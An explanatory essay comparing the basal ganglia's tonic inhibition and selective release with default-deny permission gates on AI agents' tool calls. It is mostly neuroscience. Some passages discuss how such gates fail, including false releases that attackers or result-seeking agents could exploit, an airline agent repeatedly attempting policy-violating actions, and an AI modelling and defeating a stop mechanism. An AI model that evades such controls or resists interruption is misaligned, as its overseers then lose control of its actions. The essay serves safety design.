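# Tonic inhibition with selective release as a design pattern for safe AI

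## Two systems that hold actions back by default

The basal ganglia are clusters of neurons deep in the brain, beneath the cerebral cortex. They are involved mainly in movement, and Parkinson's disease and Huntington's disease both stem from dysfunction in them. In the standard account, some of their neurons fire constantly, which suppresses the brain's movement centres. An animal makes a particular movement when the suppression of that movement lifts and other movements stay suppressed.

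Some AI systems work in a similar way. An AI that can send emails or transfer money may sit behind software that blocks every action unless a rule or a person has cleared it. In the brain's version, tonic inhibition is the steady suppression of actions, and selective release is the removal of that suppression from one target at a time. The design appeals to people working on AI safety because a system that does nothing until cleared should also do nothing when something goes wrong. Whether it does depends on how its parts work, and those in the brain and in software correspond less closely than the shared description suggests.

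### Neurons that silence other neurons

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Spikes from an excitatory neuron make the neurons they reach more likely to fire, and spikes from an inhibitory neuron make them less likely to. In the basal ganglia, the excitatory neurons mostly release the chemical glutamate and the inhibitory ones release GABA. Tonic firing continues at a steady rate even when nothing is happening, while phasic firing comes in short bursts after an event. The same neuron can do both. *A robot model of the basal ganglia* (Prescott, Montes González and colleagues, 2006) describes dopamine neurons that fire tonically at one to eight spikes a second, with bursts of about a tenth of a second when something biologically significant appears.

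The basal ganglia receive phasic excitation from almost the whole brain and send out tonic inhibition. Their two output nuclei, the internal globus pallidus (GPi) and the substantia nigra pars reticulata (SNr), inhibit the thalamus, a relay that feeds back to the cortex, and movement areas in the brainstem. In primates these output neurons fire at around 60 spikes a second, according to Humphries and Gurney, in *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain*. When neurons in the striatum, the main input nucleus, inhibit the output neurons, the output neurons fall quiet and their targets are free to fire. Neuroscientists call this release disinhibition. The University of Oregon's *Basal Ganglia*, a textbook chapter, adds that because the output neurons fire constantly, their rate can go up as well as down, so the same connection can strengthen or weaken the inhibition.

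The usual explanation for this arrangement is the action selection problem, which Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, say arises whenever two or more systems seek the same limited resource at the same time. Their example is an animal that may be hungry, thirsty and frightened at once but has only one body with which to feed, drink or flee. They call the urgency of each system's claim its salience. Some mechanism has to give the most salient system control of the body and keep the others from using it. The competing actions are often built in. *Mechanisms for selection of basic motor programs* (2005) lists walking, chewing, swallowing and eye movements among the programs that the brainstem and spinal cord already contain and that the output nuclei keep under tonic inhibition.

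Redgrave and colleagues also give an engineering argument for a central selector. If $n$ systems compete by inhibiting each other directly, they need $n(n-1)$ connections. With a central selector, each system needs one connection in and one out, or $2n$ in all. For ten systems, that is 90 connections against 20, and adding an eleventh requires 20 new connections in the first design and two in the second.

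### Language models, refusals and agents

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text, one small piece at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the network's "neurons" as information-processing nodes only loosely inspired by biological ones, with connection strengths, called weights, that training adjusts whenever the model makes mistakes. The design has no nucleus that fires constantly to inhibit the others.

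A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request, such as one for help making a weapon. Developers train models to refuse. The model produces refusals by the same process as its other replies, so a refusal is not a separate mechanism that blocks the model's output.

AI agents have no standard definition, as *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) notes. *Sapien* (2026) gives a workable one, in which an agent is a language model paired with tools. Tools are functions that fetch information (read an email) or change something (make a bank transfer). A control program called the harness runs the model and tools in a loop. At each step, it gives the model the task and the history of tool calls so far, and the model either writes the next tool call or marks the task complete.

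So the model only writes a request to move the money, and ordinary software carries it out. A gate, meaning any part of a system that determines whether a proposed action goes ahead, can sit between these two steps. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes one such design: the model proposes an action from a fixed vocabulary, a checker that contains no language model returns "allow" or "deny", and a trusted adapter executes the action if it is allowed. A default-deny gate blocks any action that no rule allows, while a default-allow gate permits any action that no rule forbids.

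### Driven, held and released

An action happens only when something drives it and nothing holds it back. If an action does not happen, the drive may be missing because no neuron has sent the command or the model has never proposed the tool call. Or the drive may be present while something holds the action back. These two cases look the same from outside.

Medical Xpress (2022) reports that researchers found a region of the mouse brain that actively suppresses the drive to act. When they removed the suppression, the mice acted impulsively, which is how the researchers knew that the mice had a strong drive to act even while it was suppressed. The drive did not seem to come from the same region, since blocking the pathway there that supposedly promotes action barely changed the animals' behaviour.

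An AI agent's gate can log the actions it refuses, so nobody has to remove the gate to find out how much it holds back. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into gates on tool calls, and tests it on an airline customer-service agent. Across 250 runs, the agent completed 28 actions that changed a record, while the gate refused 250 attempts. Most of the restraint came from the gate rather than the agent, though the completed actions alone would not have shown this.

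It matters for safety whether an action is absent because nothing drives it or because something holds it back, since only the held action would happen if the hold failed. A language model's refusal is harder to classify, because we can't tell from its text whether the model had no tendency to give the harmful answer or had one that was suppressed.

Removing inhibition from an action is also different from initiating it. Humphries and Gurney recall that by the late 1990s neuroscientists were converging on the view that the basal ganglia select movements but do not initiate them, which would explain why damage to them does not prevent movement. Arakawa (2024), in *Implementation of a Model of the Cortex Basal Ganglia Loop*, instead has the cortex choose the action and the basal ganglia control when it starts, but in both accounts the command to move comes from outside the basal ganglia.

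### The parts of a gate

Both designs have a default state, which is what happens when no one intervenes, and a hold that maintains it. In the basal ganglia the hold is active, meaning it lasts only while the output neurons keep firing. A passive hold would remain even after power or signal was lost. For example, a tool call stays unexecuted if no program picks it up. Engineers call a gate fail-closed if actions stay blocked when it breaks, and fail-open if they go through.

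The release signal is the evidence or command that opens the gate for one action, and it usually has to reach some threshold. In the model that Humphries and Gurney describe, each possible action has its own channel through the basal ganglia, and an action is selected when the output on its channel falls too low to inhibit it. This release may not be all-or-nothing. *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026) treats the weighing-up in the striatum as continuous and the disinhibition that follows as discrete, but *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016) cites evidence that basal ganglia output may be graded.

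For a threshold in software, take *KAIJU* (2026), a control layer for agents. It gives each tool call an impact score $I$ and requires

$$I \leq \min(\sigma, c)$$

where $\sigma$ is the highest impact that the current task permits and $c$ is a cap on the particular tool. The lower ceiling applies. A tool that runs commands on a computer, capped at an impact of 1, can carry out diagnostic commands but not destructive ones.

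These two thresholds measure different things, and I think it is the weakest joint in the whole analogy.

 

The basal ganglia release an action when it is salient enough, meaning that the animal's needs and surroundings support it strongly compared with its rivals. KAIJU's threshold depends instead on how much damage an action could do, so a high-impact tool call stays blocked however often the model proposes it. Redgrave and colleagues allow that evolution and learning shape salience, so bad experiences can make an action less likely to win, but their account contains no list of forbidden actions.

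A stop signal is a separate command that halts an action already released or about to be. Giossi (2024) gives the example of a skier who is about to set off down a slope, notices movement at the edge of their vision and freezes as another skier shoots past. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that, in the brain, a burst from the subthalamic nucleus briefly raises the firing of all the output neurons and so interrupts whatever action is under way. For AI agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists interruptibility among its ten principles of risk management, separately from least privilege, the rule that an agent should have only the access its task requires. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a stop mechanism is not enough on its own, because an AI system may be able to model the mechanism and act to defeat it. This is a reason to use gates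 that constrain the system before anyone needs to stop it.

| Part | Neural example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Default state | Movement areas stay suppressed | No tool call runs |
| Hold | Constant firing of GPi and SNr neurons | A checker between the model and its tools |
| Release signal | Striatal neurons silence the output neurons for one action | The checker returns "allow" for one call |
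| Threshold for release | Output on one channel falls low enough to free its target | The call's impact score is at or below the ceiling |
| Stop signal | A burst from the subthalamic nucleus | An operator's command to halt a running agent |

### Who has drawn the comparison

Comparisons between the basal ganglia and machine controllers began in robotics, well before AI agents. Redgrave and colleagues compared the brain with the roboticist Brooks's "subsumption architecture", in which higher layers of control override lower ones by fixed priority. They argued that those priorities become hard to work out as a robot grows more complex, and that vertebrates seem more flexible. Prescott and colleagues later used a basal ganglia model to control a small robot on a simulated foraging task. The model selected actions effectively under a wide range of conditions, but the robot's behaviour began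 to break up when several alternatives were highly salient at once, much as an animal's does in a conflict.

*The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) traces this line of work to EASA, an open reimplementation of the robot model with realistic physics. In *A Spiking Neural Architecture for Coordinating Arm and Locomotor Control* (2026), a simulated GPi suppresses both "walk" and "draw", then releases walking while still suppressing drawing. *Biological Blueprints for Next Generation AI Systems* (2019) includes the basal ganglia among brain structures worth borrowing for practical AI. Arakawa's model most closely resembles an agent's permission gate in form, since one part predicts an action and another outputs Go or NoGo. But all this work holds actions back to keep behaviour orderly, and Arakawa's model learns its NoGo from reward.

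Safety researchers who draw on neuroscience have mostly looked at ideas other than gating actions. The roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) summarises its proposals as copying the brain's representations and architecture, training AI on brain data and applying neuroscience methods to the insides of AI models. That summary doesn't specifically mention gating actions. An essay by one of the roadmap's co-authors, The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, concentrates on robustness, verification and understanding what people mean. Berg (2021), in *Theoretical Neuroscience For Alignment Theory*, favoured the algorithms behind empathy. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) draws an analogy with the cerebellum, and the self-driving framework *Brain-SAD* (2026) draws one with fear.

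One recent design does invoke the output nuclei by name. Grinberg, Schleisman and colleagues (2026), in *From S3Q Theory to Implementation*, propose an architecture for machine consciousness that generates motor commands all the time and needs a way to imagine an action without performing it. Their answer is a suppression gate $g$ between 0 and 1. If $u$ is the command, the output that reaches the motors is

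$$m = (1-g)\,u$$

The value of $g$ is the larger of two signals. One depends on context and is high in sleep and imagination and low in exploration. The other increases with surprise, $\epsilon$, the mismatch between what the system predicted and what it observed, along the S-shaped curve $\mathrm{sigmoid}(\kappa(\epsilon-\theta))$. For example, if the system is exploring with a context signal near zero, and $\kappa = 2$ and $\theta = 3$, then $g$ is about 0.002 when there is no surprise, and nearly the whole command gets through. At a surprise of 5, $g$ is about 0.98 and less than 2% of the command gets through.

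Grinberg and colleagues call this consistent with tonic inhibition from the GPi and SNr, yet they also write that "the default state is action". That is a fair description of the drive to act, because the commands never cease. But the inhibition works in the opposite way to that of the basal ganglia, since the system acts freely while exploring and suppresses action only when it meets something surprising. In permission-gate terms, this is closer to default-allow. They mention safety only in the conclusion, where they say that the modular design offers places to attach safety constraints in robots.

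Few people have explicitly compared basal ganglia gating with default-deny safeguards for AI, and nobody seems to have done so directly, part by part. Engineers have developed the safeguards without that comparison. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* includes a theorem that no output of the language model can cause an action the checker denies, provided the checker is correctly built and every action passes through it. The theorem does not cover false releases, which are actions the checker wrongly allows. The opposite error is a false hold, in which the gate blocks an action it should have allowed.

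In the airline test in *NOMOS*, 359 of the agent's 413 record-changing actions broke the policy without the gate, and 2 of 28 did with it. That is far less harm, at least as measured by rules that someone had written down and could check. But the two remaining violations were false releases by a gate in working order, and an attacker, or an agent trained to get results, has good reason to look for more like them. It is therefore unclear whether holding actions back by default reduces the danger or moves it to the moment of release.

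## How the basal ganglia hold and release movements

### Four steps from cortex to movement

In the standard account, the cortex first excites the striatum, the main input nucleus of the basal ganglia, but this excitation usually has little effect. About 95% of striatal neurons are of a single type, the medium spiny neuron, and *Mechanisms for selection of basic motor programs* describes these neurons as essentially silent at rest. Potassium channels in each neuron's membrane keep its voltage well below its firing threshold. Strong excitation, from the cortex or directly from the thalamus, closes these channels and lifts the neuron into an "up state" just short of firing. Further excitation then makes it fire, though only at a low rate. The up state is hard to reach without dopamine.

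Medium spiny neurons are inhibitory. Some of them connect straight to the output nuclei, forming the direct pathway, and when they fire, the output neurons slow down or stop. Otherwise the output neurons fire tonically, at about 60 spikes a second in primates and, according to Humphries in *The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output*, about 30 in rodents. *Mechanisms for selection of basic motor programs* gives a higher resting rate, about 90. Once the output neurons fall quiet, their targets in the thalamus or brainstem can respond to excitation, and the movement can begin.

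In walking, for example, a patch of brainstem called the mesencephalic locomotor region starts the movement, and circuits in the spinal cord produce the rhythm of the steps. Stimulating this region makes a mammal walk, then trot and gallop as the stimulation gets stronger. It makes a fish swim, and a bird walk and then fly. The output nuclei of the basal ganglia tonically inhibit this region, so they hold back a command centre two stages above the muscles.

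The hold therefore requires the output neurons to keep firing and the striatum to stay quiet. Constant inhibition would be a poor hold if any passing signal could interrupt it, and release is selective partly because the striatal neurons that trigger it are so hard to activate. In one hemisphere of a rat's brain, the striatum also has nearly a hundred times as many neurons as the output nuclei, about 2.8 million compared with 30,000, according to counts cited by Humphries.

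### Pauses before eye movements

The best-known evidence that a pause in inhibition releases movement comes from studies of monkeys' eye movements. The superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, controls saccades, which are quick jumps of the eyes from one point to another. In 1983 Hikosaka and Wurtz published recordings from the SNr, which sends inhibitory fibres to the colliculus. Coe, Trappenberg and Munoz (2019), in *Modeling Saccadic Action Selection*, cite those recordings as showing an inhibitory gate, in which tonic inhibition lifts from one location at the time of the movement. *Eye movement is controlled by basal ganglia-induced GABAergic inhibition* (1989) describes the two sets of neurons as near mirror images. Before a saccade towards the opposite side of the visual field, cells in the colliculus fire a burst and many SNr cells, which otherwise fire at a high rate, stop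 firing.

In 1990, Chevalier and Deniau, who had worked on disinhibition since the mid-1980s, described it as a basic process in the expression of striatal functions. According to Humphries, most of the prominent models of the basal ganglia are based on it.

In the eye-movement work, many of the SNr cells paused only when the monkey made the saccade intentionally. Other saccades evidently happened without those cells pausing, so some eye movements bypass this part of the hold. The guarantee for software gates described earlier, that no model output can cause an action the checker denies, depends on every action passing through the checker. The SNr does not seem to meet that condition, even for eye movements.

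*Activity of the Substantia Nigra Pars Reticulata during Saccade Adaptation* reports recordings from 58 neurons in two monkeys. The experimenters looked for cells that fired steadily while the monkey held its gaze and paused for visual stimuli and saccades, and they left out the cells they found with other patterns. This is a reasonable way to study pauses, but it can't show how common they are.

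### Why a pause permits a movement without commanding it

A neuron that loses its inhibition still needs something to excite it. Suppose, as a toy version, that a target neuron fires when its excitation $E$ exceeds its inhibition $I$ by more than 10, in arbitrary units:

$$E - I > 10$$

With $I = 30$ at rest and $E = 25$ arriving from the cortex, the neuron stays silent. If a pause lowers $I$ to 5, $E - I$ is 20 and the neuron fires. But if $E$ is zero, the neuron does not fire even during a complete pause.

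For saccades, the excitation comes largely from the cortex. *The active construction of the visual world* describes the SNr as a gate on many direct cortical inputs to the colliculus, each identifying a different place where the eyes might go. In *Role of the Basal Ganglia*, Hikosaka, Takikawa and Kawagoe (2000) likewise describe the sustained inhibition as selecting among cortical signals. The pause often carries too little information to specify a movement. A typical neuron in the saccade-adaptation recordings paused for jumps of 5, 10 and 15 degrees alike, so its pause could not have specified how far the eyes should move. Coe and colleagues also liken some SNr neurons, called "universal pausers", to a parking brake because a pause in their firing releases the whole visual field at once.

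After release, the movement depends on which drives are present. Coe and colleagues modelled a task in which people must look away from a spot that appears to one side. Very fast errors in the simulations came from too little inhibition before the spot appeared. Later errors occurred when the automatic signal to look at the spot was stronger than the voluntary signal to look away. More inhibition beforehand is the obvious remedy for the fast errors, but it is less obviously a remedy for the later ones, because a movement was due anyway.

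In the toy inequality, the neuron can also fire without a pause, as it does when $E = 50$ and $I = 30$. Real neurons don't simply subtract, but a strong enough drive could in principle outweigh this kind of inhibition. By contrast, a software checker that returns "deny" still blocks the call when the model proposes it more forcefully.

Lifting the hold is enough to start a movement only when the target circuit is active on its own. Some of the circuits that produce movement are, which may be why animals hold them back.

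### What the hold may be for

The built-in motor programs of the brainstem and spinal cord are much the same in every member of a species, and something has to select which one runs. According to *Mechanisms for selection of basic motor programs*, the cortex is not needed for this selection. Cats whose cortex was removed at birth walk gracefully, find food and use their forelimbs to test which route to take down from a platform. The review argues that the basal ganglia are by far the most likely structures to make the selection, with the thalamus supplying much of the input when the cortex is missing.

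*What Roles Do Tonic Inhibition and Disinhibition Play* (Benjamin, Staras and Kemenes, 2010) proposes that the selector holds motor programs under tonic, or constant, inhibition because this saves energy. Basic motor programs often involve central pattern generators, circuits that produce a rhythm without needing a rhythmic input, and these are often spontaneously active. Without inhibition, they would make the animal chew or crawl to no purpose. On this hypothesis, tonic inhibition is the default state, and the animal switches a program on by removing the inhibition.

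Tonic inhibition also controls movement outside the basal ganglia, and the clearest evidence comes from the small nervous systems of invertebrates. Staras, Kemenes and colleagues (2003) studied the circuit that controls feeding in a mollusc and found that the quiet periods between bouts came from active, maintained inhibition of a network that would otherwise have kept up its rhythm. *Tonically active interneurons gate motor output in Drosophila larvae* (2026) identifies neurons in fly larvae that fire at a high rate while the muscles are relaxed and fall silent briefly during movement. Activating these neurons with light made the larvae crawl less often, and silencing them made the whole body contract. The neurons are excitatory, and they hold movement back by driving a second set of neurons that inhibits the motor neurons.

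The energy argument is much less certain for a monkey's SNr. Benjamin and colleagues suggest saving energy as a general function of tonic inhibition, but they also list others, including raising the threshold for a response. Firing 60 times a second also uses energy, so the inhibition saves energy only if the movements it prevents would use more. *Mechanisms of Network Interactions for Flexible Cortico-Basal Ganglia-Mediated Action Control* gives a different reason for holding movements back. Sensory signals arrive constantly, and an animal that means to sit still has to keep them from triggering movements.

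If the hold exists to save energy, it is weak evidence for the design as a safety measure. A mistaken release in a snail wastes a few rasps of the mouth. Selection for saving energy would favour a hold that works well enough on average and takes little energy to run, and would do nothing in particular to prevent a rare disaster. The snail's hold also seems to loosen with need. *Distributed network organization underlying feeding behavior in the mollusk Lymnaea* reports that starved snails make more spontaneous feeding movements than well-fed ones when there is no food around, and that a neuron whose steady firing restrains the feeding rhythm helps to produce the difference. This makes sense for an animal looking for food, but an AI agent's permission gate shouldn't become easier to pass as the agent's need to finish its task grows.

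The sensory explanation is closer to the purpose of such a gate in an AI agent, which also reads a lot of text that should not trigger actions. A circuit that evolved for one purpose may still work well for another. But it does not follow that evolution has already tested this design for safety, because the circuit may have evolved for some other reason.

### Output neurons that fire more during movement

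Many output neurons increase their firing when an animal moves, although the simple version of the gate account predicts that they pause. Humphries lists eight studies, published between 1999 and 2020, that found such increases during behaviour. In several of them, the increases were as tightly timed to the action as the decreases.

In *Dynamic basal ganglia output signals license and suppress forelimb movements*, Falasconi, Kanodia and Arber (2025) suspected that the eye-movement work had given too simple a picture, because a horizontal saccade has few degrees of freedom. They trained mice to reach through a slit, grasp a food pellet, pull it back and handle it, and recorded from 646 constantly firing SNr neurons in 17 animals. They divided the task into nine time windows and checked whether each neuron's firing rate changed in each one. All but 17 neurons changed in at least one window.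 Of those 629, 72% fell below their usual rate in at least one window, 88% rose above it in at least one, and 60% did both.

A neuron might pause while the mouse reached and then fire faster while it handled the food. To test whether this was a fixed pattern that played out whenever the mouse began the task, Falasconi and colleagues looked at trials in which the sequence varied. When a reach took longer, the pauses tied to reaching lasted longer. When the mouse gave up before it got to the pellet, some neurons that normally paused at the start of retraction did not pause. When it reached twice in quick succession, the pauses came twice. The firing followed each movement separately. In *A switchboard with precision*, an interview with Stöckli (2025), Arber says the traditional view "falls far short in terms of complex movements".

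Yoshida and Hikosaka (2024), in *Contribution of glutamatergic projections to neurons*, recorded 129 SNr neurons in three macaques that could accept or reject objects shown one at a time. A monkey accepted an object by looking at it and keeping its gaze there. The neurons fired less when a rewarded object appeared and more when an unrewarded one did, and 118 of the 129 changed significantly for both. The researchers had selected neurons that responded to the task, so this proportion is not an estimate for the SNr as a whole. In two of the scenes, the experimenters showed the same pair of objects with their values swapped, and the responses swapped too, so the neurons were responding to the objects' value rather than their appearance.

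Yoshida and Hikosaka suggest that the extra inhibition briefly suppresses the reflex to look at anything new, which gives the monkey time to work out what the object is worth. In support of this, the same neurons fired more even for rewarded objects when the task was to keep looking at the centre. Saccades to bad objects were slower, and for objects on the opposite side from the recorded neurons, stronger firing went with longer delays. Such a delay is useful in a gate, but it isn't a veto on looking at the bad object. In most rejections (between 66% and 92%, depending on the monkey and the scene), the monkey's eyes jumped to the bad object and came straight back, and the increase in firing was about as large in these trials as in those where the eyes stayed put.

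Increases like these do not by themselves refute the gate account. If a movement requires a pause on one channel and firmer inhibition on many others, the average activity of all output neurons should rise. Ruan and Yin (2026), in *Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time*, found such a rise in the SNr of mice reaching for drops of water, using a fluorescent protein that brightens when neurons are active. When they imaged single cells, they found that slightly more neurons decreased their activity than increased it as the mouse lifted its paw, and that increases dominated from the reach onwards. This agrees reasonably well with the recordings by Falasconi and colleagues, although the two groups disagree about what the increases do.

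### Forcing the output up or down

Both groups tested cause and effect with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that researchers can activate or silence them with a laser. Falasconi and colleagues trained mice to press a lever within 1.5 seconds of a visual cue. On just under half the trials, they used the laser to raise SNr firing after the cue, before the mouse had moved. Lever presses became rarer while firing was high and resumed as the effect wore off. In the seven mice whose neurons they could record at the same time, the longer the extra firing lasted, the longer the mouse took to press ($R^2 = 0.89$). When a mouse did press despite the laser, the neurons that normally paused around a press still paused, which suggests that the pause is necessary for the press.

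They also found a few pairs of neurons in which a spike from the SNr cell inhibited a midbrain cell within about two milliseconds. The midbrain cell fired more when its partner paused. In the two pairs they analysed trial by trial, deeper pauses were modestly correlated with stronger responses (−0.29 and −0.35). They suggest that the timing between pause and response varied because the excitation comes from elsewhere, including the cortex. They write that the drop in SNr firing "licenses" the movement.

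Ruan and Yin found nearly the opposite. They filmed their mice at 500 frames a second and split each attempt to get water into six stages: lift, reach, open, grasp, retract and drink. If disinhibition releases movement, silencing the SNr should make reaching easier, or at least no harder. When they silenced it with a laser for four seconds, starting when the water arrived, the mice reached less often and more slowly, and stronger light suppressed reaching more. As soon as the laser switched off, the mice reached, and faster than usual. Activating the SNr for four seconds made their movements quicker and did not reduce their success.

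Silencing the SNr for 12.5 milliseconds, the briefest pulse used, aborted a reach under way, and the mouse then started again. This happened mainly while the paw was moving outwards, and a mouse already pulling its paw back was less affected. Activating the SNr for the same time sped up the paw and bent its path but didn't change the order of the reach's stages. Ruan and Yin conclude that the SNr continuously controls the details of a movement rather than merely permitting it, and say their results contradict the finding by Falasconi and colleagues that activation impairs movement.

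Some of this conflict may come from the methods. Falasconi and colleagues used a lever task and, before the movement started, stimulated either SNr cells connected to a particular forelimb area of the brainstem or an excitatory input to the SNr. Ruan and Yin used a reaching task and stimulated the SNr's inhibitory neurons more broadly, on both sides of the brain. The two teams may not have activated the same neurons.

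The silencing result is also less damaging to the gate account than it looks. Selective release means quieting some neurons while others keep firing or fire faster. Silencing them all would release the intended movement along with everything that conflicts with it, which could easily make a skilled reach fail. Ruan and Yin considered whether a small set of pausing neurons might be mainly responsible for the reach. They argue against this using a second method, in which a drug acts on engineered receptors to silence the SNr more widely. Mice given the drug still got their water, but their reaches were slower and shorter, and they needed more of them. This shows that overall SNr activity matters to a reach, but it doesn't rule out a role for the pauses, because the drug affected the pausing neurons as well.

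The activation result is harder to explain away, because adding inhibition broadly should hinder a movement or leave it alone, but the paw moved faster. Ruan and Yin say they can't rule out that many SNr neurons inhibit cells that are themselves inhibitory, in which case more SNr firing would mean less inhibition further down. Falasconi and colleagues allow for the same possibility, since the brainstem contains inhibitory neurons too.

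Ruan and Yin's preferred explanation, which they call speculative, treats the circuit as a leaky integrator, meaning one that accumulates its input over time while losing some of what it has accumulated. A simple version is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = u - \lambda x$$

where $x$ is the current motor command, $u$ is the input and $\lambda$ is the leak. With $u = 10$ and $\lambda = 2$, the command settles at 5. If the leak falls to 1, it settles at 10. They suggest that extra SNr activity reduces the leak, so the command builds up more and the paw moves faster, while a brief silence destabilises the command and lets it decay. This would account for both effects, but nobody has yet measured the leak.

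They also object that a release should come before its effect, whereas Falasconi and colleagues had found that activity in the SNr and in its targets starts to change at indistinguishable times before a reach. I don't find this objection very persuasive.

The inhibition takes effect within a couple of milliseconds, and a lag that short would be very hard to detect among changes spread over the half-second before a movement.

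### Output as a set of weights

Humphries's 2025 proposal suggests a function for the increases in firing while keeping the output inhibitory. It starts from the small number of output neurons relative to their targets. The mouse SNr has about 12,000 neurons, and Humphries estimates from tracing data that there are between 13 and 154 target neurons for each one. If each SNr neuron could only be on or off, it would carry one bit, and the whole nucleus would have about 12,000 bits to control a much larger population.

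The suggestion is that each output neuron inhibits many targets with different strengths, and that its firing rate sets how much that whole pattern counts. In matrix form,

$$D\mathbf{a} = \mathbf{f}$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ lists the firing rates of the output neurons, $D$ holds the connection strengths (all zero or negative, because the connections are inhibitory) and $\mathbf{f}$ is the resulting inhibition of each target. Take two output neurons and three targets, with

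$$D = -\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If both neurons fire at 30 spikes a second, every target receives −30. If one drops to 10 and the other rises to 50, the targets receive −10, −30 and −50. The first target is then nearly free of inhibition, the second is unchanged and the third is more inhibited than at rest, so the pause and the increase are two parts of one adjustment. Allowing increases also expands the range of possible signals. Ten neurons that can only be on or off have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, while ten that can go up, go down or stay the same have $3^{10} = 59{,}049$.

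Steady firing, the model's default, inhibits all targets equally only if each row of $D$ has the same sum, as in the example above. Humphries thinks this unlikely in a real brain, because development and learning shape the connections of each output neuron, and the totals arriving at each target need not match. If the second row were 0.2 and 0.3, that target would receive only −15 at rest, half the inhibition of its neighbours. Some actions would then need less drive than others to overcome the resting inhibition.

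### How much of the gate account survives

Neither the tonic firing nor the pauses are in dispute. "Held by default, released by a pause" still describes deliberate saccades well, at least for the many SNr cells that pause before them. The phrase needs amending for reaching, because the pauses occur alongside increases in firing that are at least as common. Pauses do accompany particular parts of the movement, and the lever experiment suggests that they are necessary. Either group's evidence seems to contradict the idea that the SNr opens once to let an action through and then plays no further part.

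If Falasconi and colleagues are right about the increases, the closest software equivalent is a gate that checks each tool call instead of approving a whole task at the start. When it allows one call, it also tightens its restrictions on others that would interfere. If Ruan and Yin are right, the SNr partly steers movement, and the comparison with a permission gate is much looser. Silencing a gate should let movements through, but in Ruan and Yin's mice, silencing the SNr in the middle of a reach ended the reach.

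## How one action is chosen and how it is stopped

An animal often has several drives to act at once, so a circuit that releases movements selectively must also choose which movement to release. Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave (2001), in *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia. I*, proposed how the basal ganglia could do this. Their model gives each possible action one number, its salience, and selects an action by comparing these numbers. It contains no information about what the actions are or what they would do. Researchers were still building robot controllers based on it in 2026.

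### How the channels compete

In the model, each action has a channel with its own group of neurons in every nucleus of the basal ganglia. The evidence for channels is fairly good at a coarse scale. *A New Framework for Cortico-Striatal Plasticity* cites separate channels for the arm, leg and face, and smaller ones within each limb for particular movements.

The output neurons of each channel receive two opposing signals. The striatum inhibits the output neurons of its own channel, more strongly when the action is more salient. The subthalamic nucleus, which also receives signals from the cortex, excites the output neurons of every channel. A salient action therefore lowers its own output and raises that of its rivals. *Selection of cortical dynamics for motor behaviour by the basal ganglia* implements the same idea by connecting each subthalamic unit to every GPi unit. Prescott and colleagues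 reported in 2006 that the largest input to their model always produced the smallest output, and that the model switched quickly when another input became the largest.

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a simplified version, which is not the published set of equations. Let $s_i$ be the salience of action $i$, and let the output of its channel be

$$y_i = \max\Big(0,\; b + w\sum_j s_j - k\,s_i\Big)$$

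Here $b$ is the resting output, $w$ is the strength of the shared subthalamic excitation and $k$ is the strength of the striatal inhibition. The circuit releases an action when its output reaches zero. Suppose three actions have saliences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with $b = 0.2$, $w = 0.3$ and $k = 1$. The saliences add up to 1, so each channel's output is $0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5$ minus its own salience. The first comes to −0.1, which the formula raises to zero, so the circuit releases that action. The other two outputs are 0.2 and 0.4. At rest all three would be 0.2, so the circuit now inhibits the least salient action twice as strongly as it does at rest.

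| Setting | Output for salience 0.6 | Output for salience 0.3 | Output for salience 0.1 | Actions released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w = 0.3$, $k = 1$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | One |
| $w = 0$, $k = 1$ | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | Two |
| $w = 0.3$, $k = 0.4$ | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.46 | None |

Without the shared excitation, the second action is released along with the first. When striatal inhibition is weak, no action is released, even though the first is still twice as salient as the next most salient one.

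Rearranging the formula gives the salience that an action needs for release:

$$s_i \geq \frac{b + w\sum_j s_j}{k}$$

In the first row of the table this threshold is 0.5, but it depends on which other actions are competing. If the first and third actions disappear, the saliences add up to only 0.3 and the threshold falls to 0.29. The circuit then releases the second action, even though its salience has not changed. This is sensible for an animal, which may as well groom when it has nothing more urgent to do. It would be a bad property in a permission gate, because a forbidden bank transfer should stay forbidden even when the agent has nothing else to try.

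Several weak competitors cause the opposite problem. With one action at 0.6 and four at 0.3, the threshold rises to 0.74, so the simplified circuit releases nothing. In the full model, the external globus pallidus (GPe) compensates for this. The GPe connects the striatum, the subthalamic nucleus and the output nuclei. Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, describe it as normalising the surrounding inhibition for different numbers of competitors.

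Bogacz, Martin Moraud and colleagues (2016), in *Properties of Neurons in External Globus Pallidus Can Support Optimal Action Selection*, discuss models that give this correction a more exact meaning. In these models, the basal ganglia compute the probability that each action is the right one. The probabilities must add up to one, so the GPe and subthalamic nucleus together supply the total to divide by. The feedback this requires is a complicated function of subthalamic activity, and Bogacz and colleagues think it unlikely that a single type of GPe neuron could compute it.

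### Dopamine sets the threshold

Dopamine acts on this contest through the striatum, whose two main populations of output neurons have different dopamine receptors. Neurons with D1 receptors form the direct pathway, while those with D2 receptors begin the indirect pathway, which passes through the GPe and raises the inhibitory output. The basal ganglia chapter of the online textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* explains the pathways' opposite effects by counting inhibitory links. The direct pathway has two between the striatum and the thalamus, which cancel out and release the thalamus from inhibition. The indirect pathway has three, so its net effect is to increase inhibition of the thalamus.

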